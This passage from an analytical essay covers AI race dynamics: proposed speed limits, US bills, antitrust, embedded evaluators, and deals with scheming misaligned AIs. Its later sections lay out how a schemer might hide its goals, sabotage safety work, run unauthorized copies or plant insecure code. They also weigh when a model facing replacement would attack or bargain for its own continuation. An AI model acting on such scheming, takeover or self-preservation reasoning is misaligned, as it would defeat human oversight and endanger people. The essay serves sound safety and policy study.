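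These objections seem decisive against using perplexity alone, but they are weaker against using it as one of several measures, because a company would find it harder to game all of them at once. Even a good set of measures would not directly give the AI side's chance of winning a conflict.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could check more easily. Gan's common rule is a cap of this kind. It would have to be strict, because halving the share of computing power that every lab uses for research lengthens the takeoff by only about four months.

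### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which could slow a company down in particular cases. They differ in what else they could do about speed:

| Proposal | Further power over speed |
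|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | None through safety standards, since it sets no binding federal ones |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would delay customers' access to new models. It would do less to slow progress at the frontier, which includes unreleased models. Unless the regulator also controlled internal use, a company waiting for permission to sell a model could keep using it to build the next one.

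Only the SAFE AI Act could directly impose a common speed rule. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's main scenario. If Congress passed it on the day the takeoff began, many of its powers might not take effect until about when AI surpassed human scientists in every field.

Congress may also pass nothing. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats will control both chambers from January and could pass a bill, but that the White House may oppose it.

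### Antitrust law

The companies could try to agree on a speed limit without waiting for Congress, but the agreement might be illegal. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a pact to delay better AI closely resembles such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The law firm Crowell & Moring, cited by Gan, says that even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

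Antitrust law allows some cooperation among competitors. Under Department of Justice guidance, courts judge certain research ventures and technical standards bodies by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks the model supports treating safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, though it doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless.

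In Gan's model, a common rule more than triples each lab's expected earnings, entirely by lowering the risk of catastrophe. Antitrust lawyers would normally be suspicious of such a gain, but it can't come from higher prices here because the labs in the model don't charge any. While the rule was in force, labs would use less computing power for research and leave more for customers, but customers would wait longer for better models. Whether customers would gain overall depends on prices and demand, which Gan leaves out.

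If a law set the speed limit, companies could follow it without making an agreement. The government could also exempt pacing agreements that met certain conditions. It would need to write those conditions narrowly, because companies that meet to discuss how fast to go could easily start discussing prices.

### Secret defection and embedded evaluators

Making a speed limit legal would not make companies obey it. If all labs slow down equally, each has the same chance of becoming the market leader as before, so a lab can still get ahead by secretly speeding up.

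A lab has a considerable temptation to cheat on a common speed rule. If one of three labs under Gan's common rule secretly arrives a year before the others, its chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to 55 percent and, by Gan's payoff formula, its expected earnings rise by about a third. The risk of catastrophe also rises, from about 6 percent to between 7 and 8 percent, but the other labs bear most of that added risk. If each lab expects the others to cheat, the rule may collapse.

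In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing themselves if they find out quickly enough when a rival speeds up. Amodei therefore wants every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organization such as METR but have roughly the same access as employees. They would see unreleased models and how a company trains them. They could tell rivals whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing its methods or plans, which might also ease the antitrust problem.

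Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned far less might hope for a job at the company they were checking, and those who earned as much would probably depend on money from the industry. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

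These are good objections to a voluntary scheme, in which a company can ask evaluators to leave if it dislikes their findings, but they are less serious if the law requires access, as Amodei now proposes. A tax on frontier companies could pay evaluators well without letting any company choose them. Evaluators with employee-like access could still miss a secret project, but it would be difficult to hide one that used a large share of a company's chips.

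### The charge of regulatory capture

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf, who by contrast wants more government control of AI companies, had made a similar charge in September. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but says that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead in the race, was preparing to sell shares, and already did much of the testing that it wanted the law to require of others.

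In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers leaked to the press. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably would have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. After safety advocates protested, the company promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

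Anthropic's draft bill also left out pacing. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explained that some ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this explanation and argues that even a compromise draft shows what a company is willing to settle for.

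Amodei's November essay answers part of the charge. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei adds that companies that obey federal law should still be liable when their carelessness causes harm. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. But the essay is not a bill, and the leaked draft is a reason to judge Anthropic by what it lobbies for.

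Karpf's alternative is tougher enforcement, including by the Federal Trade Commission, which could hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much liability could help. If each racing lab counted all the danger its own research created, instead of a third of it, the labs would cut their research share from 50 to 3.1 percent and the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Liability might not achieve all of this, because no company could pay for a real catastrophe. Even if it did, the risk would be more than five times as high as under a common rule, because the labs would still be competing for the prize.

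The capture argument is weakest against a speed limit. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so others could continue at full speed. If the frontier companies slowed to half speed, a company six months behind could catch up in a year. A leader that wanted to use regulation to hold back rivals would do better with expensive audits for everyone, since small companies would find them hardest to afford.

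## Deals with AI systems when no one controls the pace

No common rule yet limits how fast developers advance AI, so a deal with a misaligned AI in the next few years would have to hold while companies and states each choose their own pace. A single developer can still keep some promises whatever its rivals do.

A leading proposal for such deals is *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its goals and works toward them strategically, and an early schemer has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Under the proposal, people would pay an early schemer to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and help prevent a takeover by later, stronger AIs.

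### Who has to keep each promise

An AI that has read the news knows that its developer has rivals. How much that should worry it depends on who would have to keep the promise:

| Promise to the AI | Who must keep it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One developer | The developer may fail before it pays |
| Keeping a copy of the model's weights | One developer | Very little, since storage is cheap |
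| Honesty in negotiations | One developer | Developers often deceive models in tests |
| No retraining of any copy | Everyone who has a copy | Someone may steal or publish the weights |
| Slow progress at the frontier | Every frontier developer | Any one of them can speed up |
| Legal rights | A state | A later government may repeal them |
| A large share of future resources | Whoever holds power later | The developer may not be among them |

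A developer can promise to pay an AI without asking its rivals, but payment in the developer's own shares is risky for the AI. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Finnveden (2025) considers a company that sets aside 10 percent of its shares for AIs. Those shares could be worth little if the company lost the race, and in that case a rival's model would also have displaced the AI it owed. Redwood Research suggests donating the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI would then have to trust mainly the foundation, and if the foundation held a broad mix of assets, the AI's payment would not depend on its developer's success.

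It is harder for developers to prove that they are being honest. They regularly put models in invented situations to see what they do, so a model may mistake a real offer for another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies never deceive AIs about deals, and that they reserve a string of text for messages that are always honest and block outside users from sending it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* argues for adopting such a policy early.

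One company can follow an honesty policy alone, but its rivals can make the policy less believable. If those rivals cheat their own AIs, reports of it may end up in the training data of everyone's models. A thief who stole a model could also lie to it using the string meant to mark honest statements.

Such a deal has been tried at least once, on a small scale. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time and that the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed Claude's behavior no more than letting it take its objections to Fish. Later models can read that the researchers kept their promise, though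 the experiment is weak evidence of how a capable schemer would respond.

A promise that frontier progress will be slow deserves much less trust. In Gan's main scenario, if one lab nearly stops its research, the first AI to surpass human scientists arrives only about two months later, so a well-informed AI would put little value on such a promise from a single company.

Competition also weakens promises about the distant future. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and loses nothing extra if a takeover attempt fails. It will prefer a deal only if:

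share offered × chance of receiving it ≥ chance that a takeover succeeds

Finnveden imagines people sincerely offering an AI half of all future resources. He guesses that they would follow through half the time, and that the AI would halve that probability because it could not fully trust its evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5 percent of future resources to the AI. If it came from one of three evenly matched companies, and only the winner of the race could honor it, it would be worth about 4 percent. An AI with modest wants would need far less, and one company might be able to satisfy it.

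### Deals settled at once

Competition among developers cannot undo a deal that both sides have already carried out. For example, a company might give an AI computing time to use as it likes in exchange for the AI pointing out a flaw it had hidden in the company's code. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that people can complete and check in the near term, because they do not depend on long-term promises. A payment in money is less final than one in computing time, because an AI cannot legally own money and someone could take it back before the AI spends it.

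These deals are best for getting evidence of misalignment, which people can often check immediately. They cannot secure a promise not to take over, because nobody can check that promise when the deal is made.

Evidence of scheming could help people regain control of the pace. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Making deals with early schemers* expects that people would try much harder to coordinate a slowdown if a widely used AI accepted a deal and revealed that it had been scheming. The commenter adds that competition might still make a long pause difficult, which seems right. An AI's confession would be most useful if its developer shared it with rivals and governments, but the developer would have a commercial reason to keep it quiet.

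Confessing may also leave the AI worse off. Salib told Transformer that an AI that exposes itself invites its developer to modify it or keep it out of use. The payment has to make up for that loss without being so attractive that it encourages scheming. For example, an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming could scheme in order to sell the evidence.

### Short deals, renewed often

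Ongoing work requires a longer deal. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes deals in which an AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people pay it later if they can verify that it kept its promise.

Two years may be too long for a deal that fixes terms between people and the AI side as a whole. If the AI side's chance of winning rises by 0.30 a year, as in the earlier example of frequent releases, the parties need new terms at least every six months.

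Short terms also give an AI a reason to behave, since it loses future renewals if people catch it cheating. But the AI must expect to be around for those renewals. Let b be what it gains from each one, G what it could gain by cheating once, and ρ the chance that the developer still wants to deal with it next term. If cheating ends the arrangement and the AI is patient, it keeps its word when:

b × ρ/(1 − ρ) ≥ G

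With three-month terms, a model expected to stay in demand for an average of one year has a ρ of 0.75, which means three expected renewals. If rivals' releases cut that average to six months, ρ falls to 0.5 and the expected number of renewals falls to one. The same temptation might then be enough to make the model cheat.

Delayed payment helps with this. If the foundation holds back part of the money until investigators can check the AI's whole record, the AI still has something to lose after its last renewal. Redwood Research expects that future interpretability tools and trustworthy AIs could show whether a model had secretly sabotaged its work, if the company kept good records. An AI that cares only about the near future would get little from a delayed payment, so it would need more of its money up front.

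### A pledge that lapses when a rival catches up

A developer that cannot promise slow progress in all circumstances could still promise it conditionally. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 on an agreed measure of capability, and its only serious rival's model scores 94. At full speed, each gains one point a month, and each point at the frontier adds 0.025 to the AI side's chance of winning. The company pledges to go at half speed for two years, but the pledge lapses if the rival catches up. In return, its AI does honest work on safety.

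| Month | Leader's score | Rival's score | Points the leader has held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 0 |
| 6 | 103 | 100 | 3 |
| 12 | 106 | 106 | 6 |

In the first year the AI side's chance rises by 0.15, which is just within the limit if the parties renegotiate once a year. The pledge then lapses halfway through its term. If the leader can quickly use everything it held back and continues at full speed, it reaches 124 by month 24, a gain of 18 points in one year that raises the AI side's chance by 0.45. Without the pledge, that chance would have risen by 0.30 each year. The pledge therefore makes the first year safer and the second much more dangerous. Because everyone can foresee this, the human side might decide to fight at the start.

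The pledge would work better if, instead of lapsing after month 12, it let the leader match its rival but not pass it. The frontier would then rise by 12 points in the second year, a step of 0.30. That is still too large for yearly talks, but talks every six months would be enough. The rival would set the pace, but nobody would release a year's stored progress at once.

Outside evaluators with access to both companies could decide whether the rival has caught up. But they could not stop a misaligned AI from deliberately ending the pledge, for example by leaking its developer's methods to the rival.

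The developer should keep its other promises to the AI separate from the pledge. If a rival's progress also cancelled the AI's payment, the AI would lose its reason to cooperate at the most dangerous moment. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly suggests that AIs bargaining with each other might separate their basic commitments from the conditions for renegotiating them.

### Promises backed by a state

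A commenter on *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* objects that private companies have no authority to bargain for a country, let alone for humanity, and expects governments to strongly disapprove of anyone who negotiates with a known misaligned system. The post's author agrees that companies lack this authority and would welcome governments as the human party if they took the risk seriously.

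A state, unlike a company, can bind every developer in its territory. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want states to use that power to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights nearly everywhere.

Under current law, an AI's owner can take whatever the AI earns, forbid it to trade and delete it. Salib and Goldstein argue that just banning deletion would not solve the problem. People would give something up and get nothing in return, so an AI would expect them to drop the ban eventually. The ban also would not remove the commitment problem that comes with growing AI power. A contract not to attack would be no better, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

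Ordinary contracts, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power, are small enough for courts to enforce. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side gets 5,000 if it alone attacks and 1,000 if both do, while each completed trade gives both sides 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have from a successful surprise attack. Both sides attacking is still an equilibrium, because a side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing.

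Trade also lets a bargain survive larger steps in AI power, because war would destroy the gains from trade. If trade added 10 percent to the stakes each period, the limit in the running example would rise from 0.15 to 0.25. Salib and Goldstein think those gains could last even if AIs became better than people at everything, since an AI might still prefer to leave its less valuable tasks to people. They accept that an AI could become so powerful that it would lose nothing by attacking.

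An AI could spend its earnings on becoming that powerful, so Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. Courts could fine an AI that broke the rules, because it would have property to lose.

If one company let its AIs keep some of the computing power they earned, it would have less left for research than its rivals. A law like this would also remove that disadvantage relative to domestic rivals, because they would have to do the same.

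A deal under American law would not bind foreign rivals. An American court could stop an American company from taking an AI's earnings, but it could not stop a Chinese company from building a stronger AI that has no rights or duties. The ban on self-improvement would not apply to that AI, so AI progress could continue as fast as before.

The court also could not stop another country from attacking. If continued trade is worth 10,000 to an AI in Salib and Goldstein's game, the AI will keep trading unless it thinks humans are more than 83 percent likely to attack. If five states decide independently, as in the earlier calculation, it will stop trading when it thinks each state is more than about 30 percent likely to attack. Even if four states respected the AI's rights, it could not be sure that the fifth would.

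Countries could agree to recognize the rights that each grants to AIs, as they already recognize foreign companies. But a government that wants to stay ahead may be reluctant to give up control over its most useful systems, and a promise to an AI that cannot vote is easy to break. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people may not defend an AI's property as they would a neighbor's, partly because they would not expect their own property to be taken next.

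### An AI that expects to be replaced

AI systems as a group grow stronger as the frontier advances, but a particular model may not. It may have a few months near the frontier before a stronger model, perhaps from a rival company, takes its place. Such a model is a declining party too, much like Germany as Russia's army grew.

Redwood Research describes a few ways an early schemer might keep some influence after that. Its successor might happen to share its goals or might reward it for having helped, or the schemer might shape the successor's training. Redwood considers all of these unpromising, partly because a developer's failure to align the first AI shows how hard it is to give an AI chosen goals.

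Competition makes them even less promising. A model may help train its developer's next system, but it normally has no part in training a rival's. Different companies also use different data and methods, so their AIs are less likely to end up with the same goals. In the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, several people suggest deliberately varying the training of successive models so that they won't share goals, and one mentions using another company's approach. Having several competing companies already produces some of this variation.

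Whether the AI then makes a deal or attacks depends on its other options. The figures below are illustrative. They give the share of future influence that an AI expects from each choice, in percent:

| The AI's position | Waiting | Acting now | Accepting a deal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, expects to stay near the frontier | 10 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| Weak, expects replacement | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Deal |
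| Stronger, expects replacement | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | Act now |
| Stronger, expects replacement, trusts the offer more | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | Deal |

An AI that expects to be replaced has much less reason to wait. If it is weak, it has good reason to accept even a modest offer. But if it has a real chance of success, it has reason to act before it loses that chance, unless people can make a generous and believable offer. Redwood Research lists ways an AI could act without open conflict, such as working with spies, running unauthorized copies of itself or writing insecure software that a later AI could exploit.

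Replacement also weakens the argument from trade. Under the values in Salib and Goldstein's game, a model with an expected useful life of six months would have to complete about nine trades a day before trading was worth more than a successful attack.

One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* doubts that a schemer would need a deal, because companies will give useful AIs so much power anyway. This objection is serious if the AI expects to stay in use for years, but weaker if it expects a rival's product to replace it within months, since the power may then go to an AI with other goals.

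People and an early schemer could therefore have a common interest in stopping later AIs from taking over. Redwood Research thinks people have a large advantage in competing for the schemer's help, because they can negotiate openly while the later AI does not exist yet. It compares a schemer that helps its successor to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will reward them. The advantage is smaller when several companies have advanced models, because a stronger AI may already be running in a rival's data center. That AI could also make the schemer an offer, although the schemer would have little reason to trust it either.

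A successful deal with one company's AI covers only part of the danger. Finnveden notes that monitoring one lab's AIs may not be enough if several labs are building dangerous systems. He very roughly estimates that the 10 percent share scheme would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.14 percentage points. That estimate already accounts for the chance that the AIs aren't scheming, or that people would have found out about the scheming anyway.

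There may also be little time to make such deals. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a fast takeoff in which a company can control its AI without a deal until one jump in capability makes the AI so powerful that the company can't offer it enough to cooperate. Racing between developers makes a fast takeoff more likely and leaves less time to prepare. A foundation needs trustees, money and a legal structure, and Redwood Research wants it to exist early enough for future models to learn about it in training. If a company starts setting one up only after it catches an AI scheming, a rival may release a stronger model before the foundation is ready.
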